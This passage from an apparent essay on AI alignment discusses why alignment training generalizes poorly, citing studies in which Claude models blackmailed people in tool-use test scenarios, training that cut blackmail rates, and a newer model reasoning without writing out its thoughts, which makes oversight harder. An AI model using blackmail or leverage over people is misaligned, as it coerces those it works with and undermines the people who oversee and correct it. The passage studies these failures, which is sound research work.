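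The original failure doesn't look much like the pursuit of a proxy either. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude's safety training, which was almost entirely chat, didn't adequately cover tool use, so the model fell back on its initial training on text, which includes many stories about AIs that misbehave. In a related test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories of AIs behaving well cut blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Falling back on earlier training is more like what the chicks did when they went back to their first object after several days with a second one.

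Earlier training can also change what a model learns from later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the values the models were supposed to have, before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could then adopt different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on. This supports the premise that the same examples can fit more than one set of values, and it gives developers a way to influence which set a model learns.

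These methods worked, but not every attempt does. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Such failures are also getting harder to spot. According to Lindsey, the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people can learn less by reading what it writes.

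However, poor generalization is not by itself evidence for the analogy. If a trait appears only in narrow contexts, the model may have no particular aim elsewhere, or it may have a habit from its earlier training, and neither is necessarily a drive towards a proxy. Successes should count too, so if the blackmail supports the analogy, the effect of the advice conversations is evidence against at least its stronger version.

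How much test results should count depends on how far the tests are from the training. *Broadening the training set for alignment* gives the example of a network that learns to recognise forks. A new fork of a familiar design barely tests the network, and most AI evaluations are about as easy. A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a glass table, is much further from anything in the training set. Going from answering questions in a chat to running the world would be a change of that kind.

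Evan Hubinger, the lead author of the 2019 paper, holds a position that makes sense only if this distance matters. Hubinger calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (posted as evhub, 2025).
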